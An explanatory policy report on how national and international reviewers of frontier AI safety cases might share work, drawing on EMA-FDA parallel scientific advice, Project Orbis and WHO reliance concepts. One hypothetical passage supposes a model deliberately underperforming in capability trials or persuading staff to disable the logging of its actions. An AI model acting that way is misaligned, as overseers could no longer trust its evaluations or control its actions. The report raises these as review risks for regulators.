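# Shared dossiers, parallel review and reliance between national and international AI reviewers

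## Why two reviewers of one AI system might share their work

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at the limit of what AI can do at the time. Proposals to regulate these models usually call for someone other than the developer to review them before training or release. Some would require the developer to satisfy both a national regulator and an international body. Two complete reviews would take longer than one, and much of the second would repeat the first.

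Medicines regulators have dealt with this problem for two decades. A company that wants to sell a drug in many countries needs approval from many agencies, which all ask roughly the same questions about the same trials. So the agencies have learned to share the work by advising companies together, reviewing the same application at the same time, dividing it up, or relying on an analysis that an agency abroad has already written. Some of their vocabulary carries over to AI. The applicant is the company that asks for advice or approval, and the dossier is the full file of data and argument it submits. During the review, a regulator sends the applicant information requests and writes its own analysis of the dossier in an assessment report.

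An AI developer's dossier would have a safety case at its centre.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The method comes from industries such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is material that a reader can trust as fact, such as a test result. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

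In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to let a new model write code inside the company with little supervision, and claims that the model cannot switch off the system that records its actions. It argues that the recording system runs on separate machines for which the model has no password, so the model could interfere only by obtaining one. As evidence, the developer offers an audit of who holds the passwords and 500 trials in which testers told the model to obtain one and it failed every time.

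A reviewer can object to this argument on several grounds. The model may have held back during the trials, which would make the evidence weak. The argument doesn't account for the possibility that the model might persuade an employee to stop the recording. The claim covers only the developer's own machines, so it doesn't help a customer. A real safety case contains many such claims, arranged under a top-level claim that the whole system is acceptably safe, and two competent reviewers may well find different flaws in it.

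Safety cases are harder to write for AI than for aircraft. Engineers build a flight control system to a specification and can reason from the design to the behaviour, whereas developers train a language model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and find out afterwards what it can do. Lee and colleagues add that there is often no certified standard to measure against, so the case's writers may have to argue that the AI is no worse than what people used before. A supplier may also update a model without notice, and the case then describes a system that no longer exists. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check each case before approval, and that a registry store the checked cases and share them across agencies.

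### A national regulator and an international body

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how national and international review might develop. Companies would first notify their government of a planned frontier training run. Later, they might have to submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence on expected capabilities, information security and testing plans. Eventually, they could need the regulator's approval to start the run, as is already required for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments, and a further approval to release the model.

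Belfield places an International AI Agency above the national regulators, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The agency would harmonise and monitor the national regimes. A country without a certified regime could not import advanced AI chips, which gives governments a reason to join. National regulators would review training runs, while the agency would mainly review the regulators. In a stricter version, the agency would approve runs or models itself, so one developer would face two reviewers.

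There are reasons to want both national and international review. A national regulator has legal power over the company and its data centres, which an international body would lack unless states granted it. But the regulator's government may want its own industry to win, and a dangerous model can do harm far from where it was trained, so other governments would have grounds to ask for a judgment that does not depend solely on the home regulator. Lifland (2026) gives another reason in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so American rules alone could not provide that time.

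The weight an international verdict would carry is a separate choice. In medicines regulation, a central European Union decision binds the member states, while a joint procedure in southern Africa produces recommendations that each country takes into account in its own decision.

### Who reviews frontier models now

The main public evaluators are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. None of them issues a licence that developers need before training or releasing a model. In 2024 Belfield listed an international network of such institutes, with members including Japan, Korea, Singapore and Canada. The network links evaluators but has no approval powers.

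American rules are still changing. California and New York require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their models' capabilities and risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It proposes also requiring developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a frontier developer's June 2026 blueprint that would write several state laws into federal law, bar states from going further, and strengthen CAISI and make it the government's leading evaluator of frontier models.

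Private evaluators do some of the closest reviews of AI systems. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to an independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

No international body licenses frontier models, and countries are unevenly prepared to support one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference with contributors from several countries, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most were fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents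 and near misses. For now, a second reviewer in many countries would therefore have little evaluation work of its own to contribute. The report recommends that countries coordinate their model evaluations so that the results are comparable and others can review them.

### Plans for outside review at the end of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Anthropic would itself have to obey the rules he was asking for. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlines legislation in five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

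Companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or organisations they license would then test the model. Evaluators with roughly an employee's access would check whether the company's safety practices work as described. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release through a defined administrative process. Amodei opposes a general pause and wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety, but the plan's reviewers are national.

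The speed limit is a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, which it may lengthen, and has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, according to The Straits Times.

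Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day rule, if it began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. A 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. Both figures come from a forecasting model and are very uncertain. Lifland supports the wait but doubts the plan's proposal to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching gains in safety, and would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Lifland thinks the science of assessing these risks is so immature that blocking decisions will depend on contested judgment calls. If that is right, two reviewers could honestly disagree about the same safety case.

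At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) summarises it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* as a set of commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the Accord is "morally binding" and leaves room for later federal legislation.

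The Accord had no dates until the White House published them on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for a first compliance review by an independent committee of its board. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes on 6 December that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Because each company hires its own auditor, the Accord adds private reviewers but gives no public body a decision to make.

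### Five forms of sharing

The forms below are ordered by how much the second reviewer depends on the first, from least to most. Several of the definitions come from the World Health Organization (WHO) guidance *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021), published as Annex 10 in No. 1033 of the WHO Technical Report Series. The guidance is for all medicines regulators, whatever their resources.

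With a **common dossier**, the applicant prepares one file in one format and submits it to both reviewers, adding local material where the law requires it. The reviewers need not speak to each other. Medicines regulators use such a format, the Common Technical Document, which WHO cites as an example of how shared standards make reliance easier.

In a **parallel review**, both reviewers receive the dossier at about the same time, and each assesses all of it. They compare notes as they go and may combine their information requests so that the applicant answers each question only once.

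In **work-sharing**, the reviewers divide the dossier, and each assesses a part for all of them. For a drug, one agency might take the manufacturing data and another the clinical trials. WHO uses the word more broadly, for any regulatory task that two or more authorities carry out together. Its term "joint assessment" covers both parallel review and dividing the dossier. The distinction between the two matters because in parallel review two teams examine each piece of evidence, while in work-sharing often only one does.

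In **reliance**, one regulator does its assessment first and another uses that work. Under WHO's definition, the second regulator "takes into account and gives significant weight to" the assessments of another authority or trusted institution in reaching its own decision. It remains independent and responsible for that decision. The authority whose work it uses is called the reference regulator.

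**Recognition** means that the second regulator accepts the first regulator's decision without making a further assessment of its own. WHO treats it as a special, more formal kind of reliance, which usually needs binding legal provisions. It should rest on evidence that meeting the first regulator's requirements is enough to meet the second's. Mutual recognition, in which each side accepts the other's decisions, takes a long time to arrange because the two sides must first show that their systems are equivalent.

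Under reliance, the second regulator uses the first regulator's analysis but may find it inadequate, whereas under recognition it accepts the first regulator's decision.

A regulator can rely on another's assessment to different degrees. In the lightest form, it only verifies sameness, meaning that the product is the one the reference regulator assessed. It may also check whether the foreign conclusions hold at home, where patients, diseases or climate may differ, or reassess the main data in shortened form using the foreign report. WHO wants regulators to verify sameness in every case. For a tablet, sameness covers composition, strength, manufacturing process and intended use, among other things. An AI model is easier to alter than a tablet. Further training, different tools or different instructions can change its behaviour even when the product keeps its name.

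WHO also suggests that regulators build trust in stages, exchanging assessment reports before attempting joint work and perhaps starting with lower-risk products. Reviewers of frontier AI would find it hard to start with lower-risk products, because the models that need two reviewers are the ones people fear most.

### Time, effort and separate judgments

The definitions partly determine which of these forms save time, which save effort, and which leave two separate judgments at the end. Two intervals determine the delay. The submission gap is the time between filing with the first regulator and filing with a later one, and the review time is the time between filing with a regulator and that regulator's decision. Suppose that each of two reviewers needs 60 days for a full assessment, and without coordination the developer files with the second only after the first has decided.

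| Arrangement | Days until both have decided | Full assessments | Basis of the second decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dossiers, one after the other | 120 | Two | Its own assessment |
| Common dossier, one after the other | 120 | Two | Its own assessment |
| Parallel review | 60 | Two | Its own assessment and the other's comments |
| Work-sharing, in equal halves | 30, plus time to join the parts | One between them | Half its own work, half the other's |
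| Reliance | 60, plus a shorter second review | One, and part of another | The other's report, with its own checks |
| Recognition | 60, plus a check of sameness | One | The other's decision |

These figures are idealised. They assume that nobody waits for an answer from the applicant and that coordination takes no time or effort. Even so, they show that a common dossier alone saves the developer some writing but does not reduce the reviewers' work. Parallel review halves the delay but saves little labour. Two reviews in sequence would overrun even the 90 days in Amodei's waiting period, while parallel review would fit within the 60.

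Faster review clearly helps a patient who needs a drug. The benefit is less clear for frontier AI, because Amodei and Lifland both want powerful models to be delayed. But a delay does more good if the reviewers finish early and the developer spends the remaining weeks fixing problems, and nobody benefits when two teams run the same test because they didn't talk to each other.

A separate judgment can catch flaws that the first reviewer misses. The chance that both reviewers miss a dangerous flaw is the chance that the first misses it, multiplied by the chance that the second misses it given that the first did. If each misses one flaw in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, one flaw in a hundred gets past both. Under recognition, the second reviewer misses whatever the first missed, so one flaw in ten still gets through and the second approval adds no protection. The other forms fall somewhere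 between. Even in parallel review, both teams may trust the same faulty test in the developer's dossier and make the same error, although each has done its own reading.

A second veto also increases the number of safe models refused. If each reviewer independently refuses 5% of safe models, a developer who needs both approvals will be wrongly refused in nearly 10% of cases. Reviewers who compare notes can lower that figure by clearing up misunderstandings, but the more sceptical reviewer may also drop a sound objection as a result.

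## Parallel scientific advice from the US and EU medicines agencies

Two regulators can start exchanging views on a drug years before its developer applies for approval. The developer has to decide which patients to test the drug on, what to compare it with and which result would count as success. If it chooses badly, it may finish a long and expensive trial and then learn that a regulator wanted a different one. Medicines agencies therefore offer scientific advice, in which the company sends its plans and questions and the agency's experts reply.

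The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines for the United States. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses them for the European Union, where the European Commission makes the final decision based on EMA's recommendation. Companies that want to sell in both markets typically consult the two agencies separately, often one after the other, and ask nearly the same questions twice, according to *EMA-FDA Parallel Scientific Advice* (Thor, Vetter and colleagues, 2023). They also have to explain each agency's views to the other. Sandra Kweder of the FDA's Europe office said at a March 2022 webinar that companies often relay those views inaccurately, as reported in *FDA, EMA tout benefits of parallel scientific advice program* (Eglovitch, 2022).

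Since 2005, companies have also been able to seek parallel scientific advice, in which the FDA and EMA consider the same questions at the same time, talk to each other, and then meet the company together.

### The timetable

The company sends one request letter to both agencies. It names the product, explains why a joint discussion would help, and lists the questions and the goals for the meeting. It also authorises the agencies to exchange everything they know about the product, including trade secrets. Without that consent, the experts would have to avoid discussing manufacturing details and unpublished results, which are often the subject of their questions.

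If both agencies accept, the company prepares a single package of background material and detailed questions. The clock starts when EMA has validated the package, that is, checked that it is complete. Thor and colleagues give this timetable:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | EMA validates the package and the procedure begins |
| 15–25 | Each agency discusses the questions internally |
| 30–34 | The FDA sends EMA its preliminary comments, and EMA sends the FDA its list of issues |
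| 35 | The two agencies meet without the company |
| 65 | Both agencies meet the company |
| 75 | EMA sends its letter of advice |
| 95 | The FDA sends its final minutes, which contain its advice |

Each agency's experts discuss the questions among themselves by about day 25, and only afterwards read the other agency's comments. This order protects each agency's independence to some extent. If they started with a joint meeting, the more confident team could set the direction for both.

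After the day-35 meeting, each agency sends the company preliminary written feedback, which may include requests to clarify or expand a proposal. The company then has a few weeks to prepare for the 90-minute joint meeting. If, for example, the FDA wants a new drug tested against a placebo while EMA wants it compared with the best existing treatment, a company that had consulted them separately might run two trials. In the joint meeting, it can propose one trial with three groups of patients and ask both agencies whether they would accept it.

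Eglovitch describes a case that Thorsten Vetter of EMA presented at the webinar. A company developing a drug for children with inflammatory bowel disease could not recruit enough patients for its phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually comes before an application. Through the joint procedure, it agreed with both agencies on a more complex multinational design. Vetter (2017), in *Recent update of the guidance for Parallel EMA/FDA scientific advice*, mentions another success, in which the agencies harmonised the design of an efficacy study for a drug already on the market. Both examples show that the programme can work, but officials picked them to promote it, so they may not be typical.

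### What the agencies promise

The EMA and FDA set out their terms in *General Principles EMA-FDA Parallel Scientific Advice* (July 2021). They commit to keeping the company's information confidential and to trying to give answers that converge. The company should come away with a clearer understanding of what each agency requires and why any requirements differ.

Each agency gives its own advice and keeps its authority over the eventual application. Under the principles, companies should not expect the two agencies to make similar recommendations or to reach similar decisions later. Either agency may decline a request, and an accepted request covers one procedure on a specific issue, not a series of follow-ups. The usual fees still apply.

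A company whose request fails can still consult each agency through its normal procedure. Another, lighter option is consultative advice, in which one agency leads and invites a few experts from the other to join its discussions. Those experts comment only on the main issues, and only the lead agency gives written advice.

Parallel scientific advice takes place before the company applies for approval. Other programmes, such as Project Orbis for cancer drugs, deal with the application itself. Early advice is attractive for AI because a developer could ask two reviewers which tests they would accept as evidence before running any of them.

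### Results from 2017 to 2021

In 2022, Thor and colleagues, officials who oversee the programme at both agencies, reviewed its previous five years. They found 37 requests, of which the agencies accepted 26. In four of those cases the company withdrew or never sent its package, which left 22 completed procedures. Neither agency abandoned a procedure once it had accepted the request.

Of the 11 requests that failed, four came too early, for example before the company had opened discussions with the FDA about testing the product in people. Another four involved a medical device, which EMA could not advise on at the time but now can, and the other three failed for various reasons. The largest group of accepted requests (23%) concerned digestive, metabolic, rare and genetic diseases (Schneider, 2023, *EMA-FDA parallel scientific advice program has ‘limited’ uptake*). This fits the agencies' stated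 preference for products that address an unmet need. They limit the programme because it takes extra staff time on both sides.

Thor and colleagues examined the timing of the seven requests that the agencies accepted in 2020:

| Stage | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| From request to acceptance | 13 |
| Preparing and validating the package | 67 |
| From validation to EMA's final letter | 79 |

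The last figure excludes one case that ran into the August holiday of EMA's advice committee and took 105 days. With that case included, the average is 83 days. The FDA's minutes may arrive up to 20 days after EMA's letter, so a company that needs both should allow somewhat longer.

The three stages add up to 159 days. Vetter told the webinar that the process takes five to six months, about as long as consulting one agency. If so, a company that would otherwise consult the agencies in sequence could save several months. But a good part of the 159 days depends on the company. The preparation stage took from 47 to 93 days, and its length varied with whether the company had its data ready, sent a deficient package, or asked EMA for a preliminary meeting. In these seven cases, the agencies kept close to their timetable once the review had begun.

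### Why so few companies use it

The agencies completed only four to seven joint procedures a year, 22 in total over five years. The yearly totals in *Updates from EMA on scientific advice* (Gravanis, 2025) add up to 3,578 EMA advice procedures of all kinds over the same period. The joint procedures equal about 0.6% of that total.

Interest was already limited in 2017, when Vetter listed four reasons: companies did not know about the programme, thought the process difficult, preferred to talk to each agency separately, or doubted how far the agencies would converge. Companies have also complained that the process is unpredictable and too long, according to Citeline's *US FDA And EMA Officials Work To Boost Interest*, although officials reply that recent timings do not support these complaints. Thor and colleagues admit that neither the agencies nor the industry had promoted the programme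 widely.

Better publicity would not change the preference for separate meetings. A company that sees the agencies one at a time can settle a point with the first and present it to the second as settled. In a joint meeting, one agency may adopt an objection that the other raises. The company also gets both agencies' demands at once, and these may conflict. Kweder, in *Considering a PSA Request?*, tells companies that joint advice may add little where the two agencies' published guidelines already match.

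In 2021 the agencies opened an offshoot of the programme, a pilot for complex generics, which are copies of drugs that are hard to compare with the original by standard methods. The pilot has fared no better than the main programme. More than two years after it opened, only two applicants had completed the process, according to Citeline's *FDA-EMA Pilot Advice Scheme On Complex Generics Sees Slow Uptake*. Gingery (2024), in *Parallel Scientific Advice*, asks whether EMA's fee deters companies and suggests that many may not know the pilot exists.

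There is no sign that demand for the main programme has picked up since 2021. In December 2025, EMA told industry representatives that it would survey companies because it was receiving so few applications for parallel advice, but it didn't say how few (EMA, *Highlight report from the 15th Industry Stakeholder Platform on Research and Development*, 2026). Demand for scientific advice overall has grown, however. EMA started 479 procedures of all kinds in the first half of 2026, up from 385 a year earlier (Gravanis, *Updates from EMA on scientific advice*, 2026).

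The interim results of the survey, presented in July 2026, are a little puzzling in this light, because companies seem to favour joint advice in principle but are less keen to apply for it. EMA's *Highlight report from the 16th Industry Stakeholder Platform on Research and Development* (2026) describes strong industry support for the agencies' cooperation, along with requests for better efficiency, transparency, communication and coordination.

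### How often the agencies agree anyway

Most drugs reach the FDA and EMA without joint advice, and the two agencies still usually make the same decision. Kashoki and colleagues, a team from both agencies, compared their decisions on 107 applications for new medicines between 2014 and 2016. According to a summary co-written by Paquet, the agencies agreed on whether to approve in 91% of cases at first, and in 98% after companies had resubmitted applications or asked for a re-examination.

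The two were corifollitropin alfa, a fertility drug, and ataluren, for a muscle-wasting disease. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff, reports that EMA backed both and the FDA backed neither. The split over ataluren ended in March 2025, when the European Commission declined to renew its EU approval, which had been conditional on further evidence.

Kashoki and colleagues also looked at cases where the agencies approved a drug on different terms, for example for a wider or narrower group of patients. According to EMA, decisions diverged most often because the agencies drew different conclusions about whether the drug worked, and next most often because they had seen different clinical data. Companies usually filed with the FDA first, so EMA often had extra trials or longer follow-up to consider, and in those cases it was more likely than the FDA to grant a standard approval or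 a broader use. Some of the apparent disagreement therefore came from the gap between submissions, and two reviewers who receive the same dossier on the same day would avoid that part.

Agreement was much lower on a different kind of decision. Both agencies give extra support to promising drugs early in their development, through the breakthrough therapy and regenerative medicine programmes at the FDA and a scheme called PRIME at EMA. Hanaizi, Kweder and colleagues (2022), in *Considering Global Development?*, examined 176 requests that companies had made on both sides by the end of 2020. The agencies decided alike on 112 of them (64%), granting 55 and denying 57, if withdrawn requests count as denials. They split on the other 64:

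| Main reason for the split | Requests |
|---|---|
| Different reading of the same data | 38 |
| Different programme rules | 13 |
| Different data submitted | 9 |
| Different treatments already available in the two regions | 4 |

The main difference in the rules was that EMA reserved its scheme for drugs at an early stage. But well over half of the split decisions came from differences in judgment. Hanaizi and colleagues found no pattern in these cases, except perhaps among cancer drugs. In all seven cancer cases they could compare, the FDA said yes and EMA said no because the agencies disagreed on whether the evidence was sufficient.

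Hanaizi and colleagues expect such disagreement when the data are preliminary. By the time a company applies for marketing approval, large trials have usually settled much of what experts could disagree about. Reviewers of a new AI model would probably be closer to the early stage because they have few settled standards to measure it against, and they should expect to disagree more often than the 91% figure suggests.

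The agencies can also reach the same decision through different reasoning. *FDA first to global follow-on* covers cancer drugs that the FDA approved through faster routes before other regulators did. In 19 of 28 later EMA approvals, the EMA used the same main trials as the FDA but differed on at least one of three parts of the analysis. According to *Mandatory requirements for pediatric drug development in the EU and the US*, the agencies made similar decisions for 109 of 131 drug uses on the narrower question of whether companies must also study the drug in children.

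All these studies leave out drugs that were submitted to only one agency. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) counts 347 new drugs that both agencies approved between 2013 and 2023, 185 that only the FDA approved, and 42 that only EMA approved. When only one agency approved a drug, the other did not necessarily refuse it, since the company may never have applied there.

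### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug from the American company Biogen, shows how much the two agencies' conclusions can differ. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen tested it in two trials of nearly identical design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 1,600 patients each. Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail.

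Later data changed the findings for one trial, EMERGE, in which patients on the high dose declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of about 0.4 points on an 18-point dementia scale. In ENGAGE, the high dose did no better than placebo. Biogen argued that too few patients in ENGAGE had received the full dose for long enough. Sceptics replied that a company can nearly always find an explanation for a failed trial once it has seen the results.

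In November 2020 the FDA put the evidence to a panel of outside advisers. Ten of the 11 voted against treating EMERGE as primary evidence that the drug worked, and one was uncertain. The agency's statisticians were also unconvinced. The FDA still approved the drug in June 2021, using accelerated approval, which allows it to rely on a measurable change that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. It accepted the fall in amyloid in both trials as that change, and required Biogen to run another trial to confirm the benefit.

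EMA's committee recommended refusal in December 2021. It found that the results of the two trials conflicted and that nobody had established a link between less amyloid and slower decline. Brain scans of some patients had also shown swelling or bleeding, and the committee doubted that doctors could monitor and manage this in ordinary practice. Biogen asked for a re-examination but withdrew the application in April 2022, before the committee had finished, so the European Commission never made a final decision. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it was giving up the drug and ending the confirmatory trial, which will therefore not produce the results that might have settled the dispute.

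Part of the disagreement was legal, because the FDA used a route that let it accept a fall in amyloid in place of a proven benefit. But both agencies faced the same scientific question of whether that fall predicted any benefit for patients. Joint advice on trial design would not have settled it, because the dispute was over how to interpret two trials that had stopped early and gave conflicting results. If the EU had recognised the FDA's decision, it would have approved a drug that its own experts considered unproven.

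### Whether cooperation explains the agreement

Officials tend to credit cooperation for the high rate of agreement. Zaide Frias, then head of EMA's human medicines evaluation division, said the agreement resulted from expanded dialogue since 2003. Elsewhere in the same announcement, EMA says only that the agencies' joint working groups may contribute to it.

Parallel advice can't explain much of this agreement, because the agencies run only four to seven procedures a year, covering a small share of the drugs they go on to assess. Their other contacts are more plausible causes. The FDA and EMA run more than 30 technical groups in which their experts discuss problems without companies present, and both help to write international guidelines. But the study by Kashoki and colleagues was the agencies' first comparison of their approval decisions, so it can't show whether agreement has risen since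 the cooperation began.

Two agencies with no contact would also agree often, because they see much the same trials and companies rarely pay for an application that they expect to fail. If each agency approved 95% of applications at random, they would both approve 90.25% and both refuse 0.25%, and so would agree on 90.5%. An agreement rate of 91% between the FDA and EMA therefore means little without knowing how often each of them refuses. In the early-support programmes, where grants and denials were about equally common, chance would produce agreement in at most about half of cases, and the actual figure was 64%. The agencies were also cooperating throughout that period, which suggests that agreement depends more on the strength of the evidence than on how much the reviewers talk.

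There is less direct evidence for joint advice. Thor and colleagues say that the meetings commonly bring the agencies' advice closer together, but they run the programme and do not report how often this happens. They also do not report how the 22 products fared when the companies applied for approval. Simply comparing these products with other drugs would not show whether joint advice works, because the programme attracts products with no simple path to approval, on which the agencies would be more likely to disagree. Its products could therefore show less agreement than average even if joint advice were working well. A fairer test would record each agency's position on every question before day 30, while neither has seen the other's comments, and compare it with the final letters.

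## Project Orbis: cancer drugs reviewed in several countries at once

Companies usually file a new cancer drug with the FDA first and with other regulators months later. Patients in other countries therefore wait for both the later filing and their own regulator's review. In May 2019 the FDA's Oncology Center of Excellence started Project Orbis to shorten both waits. Under Orbis, several regulators review the same application at about the same time, exchange analyses and questions, and then decide separately.

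Companies use Orbis much more than parallel scientific advice. By early September 2024, the FDA had approved 101 cancer medicines through Orbis, and 88 of them also had approval in at least one partner country (Skerritt, Mayer and Francer, 2025, *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*).

### The first case

On 17 September 2019 the US, Canadian and Australian regulators all approved lenvatinib combined with pembrolizumab for advanced endometrial cancer, according to *Regulatory Reform Outcomes and Accelerated Regulatory Pathways for New Prescription Medicines*. This cancer starts in the lining of the womb. The FDA used accelerated approval, the route it later used for aducanumab, and the other two regulators used their own conditional routes.

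The regulators wanted to use this first review to find where their teams differed, according to the FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions*. They compared their labels, the official texts that tell doctors how to use a drug, and found only minor differences. But Canada approved a slightly different indication, meaning the disease and group of patients for which a company may market the drug.

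The review was fast partly because it also used Real-Time Oncology Review, an American programme in which a company sends the FDA its trial results in instalments before the full application is ready. *Maximizing Regulatory Review Efficiency* notes that this was the first case to combine Orbis with that programme. About half of the later Orbis drugs used it too, which makes it harder to tell how much time the international cooperation saved.

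### From nomination to decision

Either the company or the FDA's review team can propose an application. The drug should generally qualify for the FDA's priority review, a faster track for treatments that would be clearly safer or more effective than existing ones. The company sends the FDA a global submission plan, which lists the regulators it wants to involve and when it will file with each. It must choose at least one regulator besides the FDA, according to Health Canada's *Project Orbis*. The FDA passes the plan and the main trial results to those regulators, and each decides whether it is interested and has staff available.

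The company also signs a separate letter of consent for each agency. Each letter lets the FDA share any data about that one application, so the company needs new letters if it later applies to use the same drug against another cancer. The regulators also have confidentiality agreements with one another.

The dossiers do not have to be identical. *Meeting report* (Algorri, Acharya and colleagues, 2022) summarises a discussion between FDA staff and drug companies, who expected differences in packaging, specifications and names. The regulators share a template called the Assessment Aid. The company fills in summaries of its data and its own position, and the FDA's reviewers add their findings, including any deficiencies. The template for manufacturing data is about 80 pages long and grows to about 150 by the time the reviewers have finished. A reviewer in Singapore can therefore read the company's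 claim and the FDA's response in one document.

The reviewers also hold regular conference calls. Partners agree to join at least five for a new drug, or three for a new use of an existing one. One of the first new drugs needed 21 meetings on manufacturing. FDA staff said they now need fewer, but Orbis still takes a lot of their time, partly because the calls span so many time zones.

Each agency can send its own information requests to the company, but it normally shows them to the other agencies first. Suppose Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator, wants to know why many patients dropped out of a trial. It circulates the question, and a Canadian reviewer may point out that the company has already answered it or suggest asking about side effects at the same time. If the question is still needed, Swissmedic sends it to the company's Swiss office, and the company sends its answer to every agency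 that has the application. In urgent cases, an agency can send the question first and show it to the others shortly afterwards.

The arrangement seems to prevent a lot of repetition. Merck filed its cancer drug belzutifan with different agencies over five months. According to Algorri and colleagues, a Merck representative said the partner agencies did not repeat questions the company had already answered.

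No agency has to wait for the others, so the FDA can approve a drug while the company is still answering questions from Canada's regulator. Each regulator keeps its own deadlines, negotiates its own label and can refuse a drug that the rest approve. They also inspect factories separately and tell one another the outcome, but do not share the inspection reports.

These separate timetables work less well when the agencies' timing rules differ. The EMA stops its review clock while a company corrects deficiencies, whereas the FDA lets the clock run. Algorri and colleagues mention this difference as an obstacle to expanding Orbis to other regions.

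Tucatinib, a breast cancer drug from the American company Seagen, shows how fast the process can be. Seagen filed with five agencies within 30 days. The FDA approved the drug four months after filing, and the other four agencies followed within the next four months. By Seagen's account, this cut the partners' review times by about half on average. Tucatinib was the first entirely new drug to go through Orbis, and not all later ones have been reviewed as quickly.

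### Types A, B and C

The amount of cooperation depends on when the company files with each partner. Health Canada distinguishes three types:

| Type | When the company files with the partner | What the partner receives |
|---|---|---|
| A (regular) | Within 30 days of filing with the FDA | Shared reviews, exchange of questions, joint meetings |
| B (modified) | More than 30 days after filing with the FDA | FDA review reports, some questions and meetings, possibly an overlapping review |
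| C (written report only) | After the FDA has approved the drug | The FDA's completed review documents |

One drug can fall under several types, because the company may file in Canada within a month and in Brazil a year later.

Type A is full parallel review. If an Australian reviewer spots a weakness in the main trial, the FDA can still ask the company about it before making its decision. Type C is a form of reliance, because the partner has no joint meetings with the FDA and works from its finished report. Type C covers only drugs the FDA has already approved, so the report is always favourable.

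Skerritt and colleagues say that Type C is the most common type overall and describe it as information-sharing in practice. Regulators have therefore reviewed drugs side by side less often than the total number of Orbis approvals suggests. Skerritt and colleagues want companies to use Types A and B more. Type A was more common at first, making up 72% of applications from June 2019 to June 2020, according to Algorri and colleagues. It was also the most common type in Switzerland between 2020 and June 2024, with 35 applications, compared with 12 of Type B and 21 of Type C, according to *Project Orbis*, a presentation by Atiek, a Swissmedic manager.

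The sharing of finished reports is spreading beyond cancer drugs. The FDA (2026) announced a programme in November that gives companies its review documents with few redactions, which they can pass to regulators abroad. The programme began with certain HIV drugs, and the FDA intends to open it to all novel drugs in January 2027.

### Members and numbers

The FDA's *Project Orbis* page now lists eight partners, the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Israel, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Japan joined most recently, as an observer in 2023. The EU does not take part, although the FDA and EMA have discussed cancer drugs in a separate working group since 2004.

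The Australian figures for the first year, 60 applications and 38 approvals, must count each country separately, because the FDA had approved only 25 drugs or new uses through Orbis by the end of 2020. *Clinical benefit, reimbursement outcomes, and prices of FDA-approved cancer drugs* (Jenei, Gentilini and colleagues, 2024) gives that figure and counts 81 FDA approvals by 1 November 2023, a third of all the agency's cancer approvals since Orbis began. The yearly number peaked at 27 in 2021 and was 12 in the first ten months of 2023. Some of that fall may reflect a delay in listing, because the FDA adds Type C cases to its list only once the paperwork is complete.

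Canada and Australia, the two original partners, have approved the most drugs through Orbis. By late summer 2024, Canada had approved 70 and Australia 64. Canada had reviewed nearly 80 by the end of 2025 (Lau, Mitha and Wills, 2026, *Assessing the Opportunity for an Accelerated Access Pathway*). Brazil listed 33 approvals for 2021 to 2023, 25 of them for new uses of drugs already on its market (*New Oncologic Drugs from 2008 to 2023*).

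### Time saved in Switzerland

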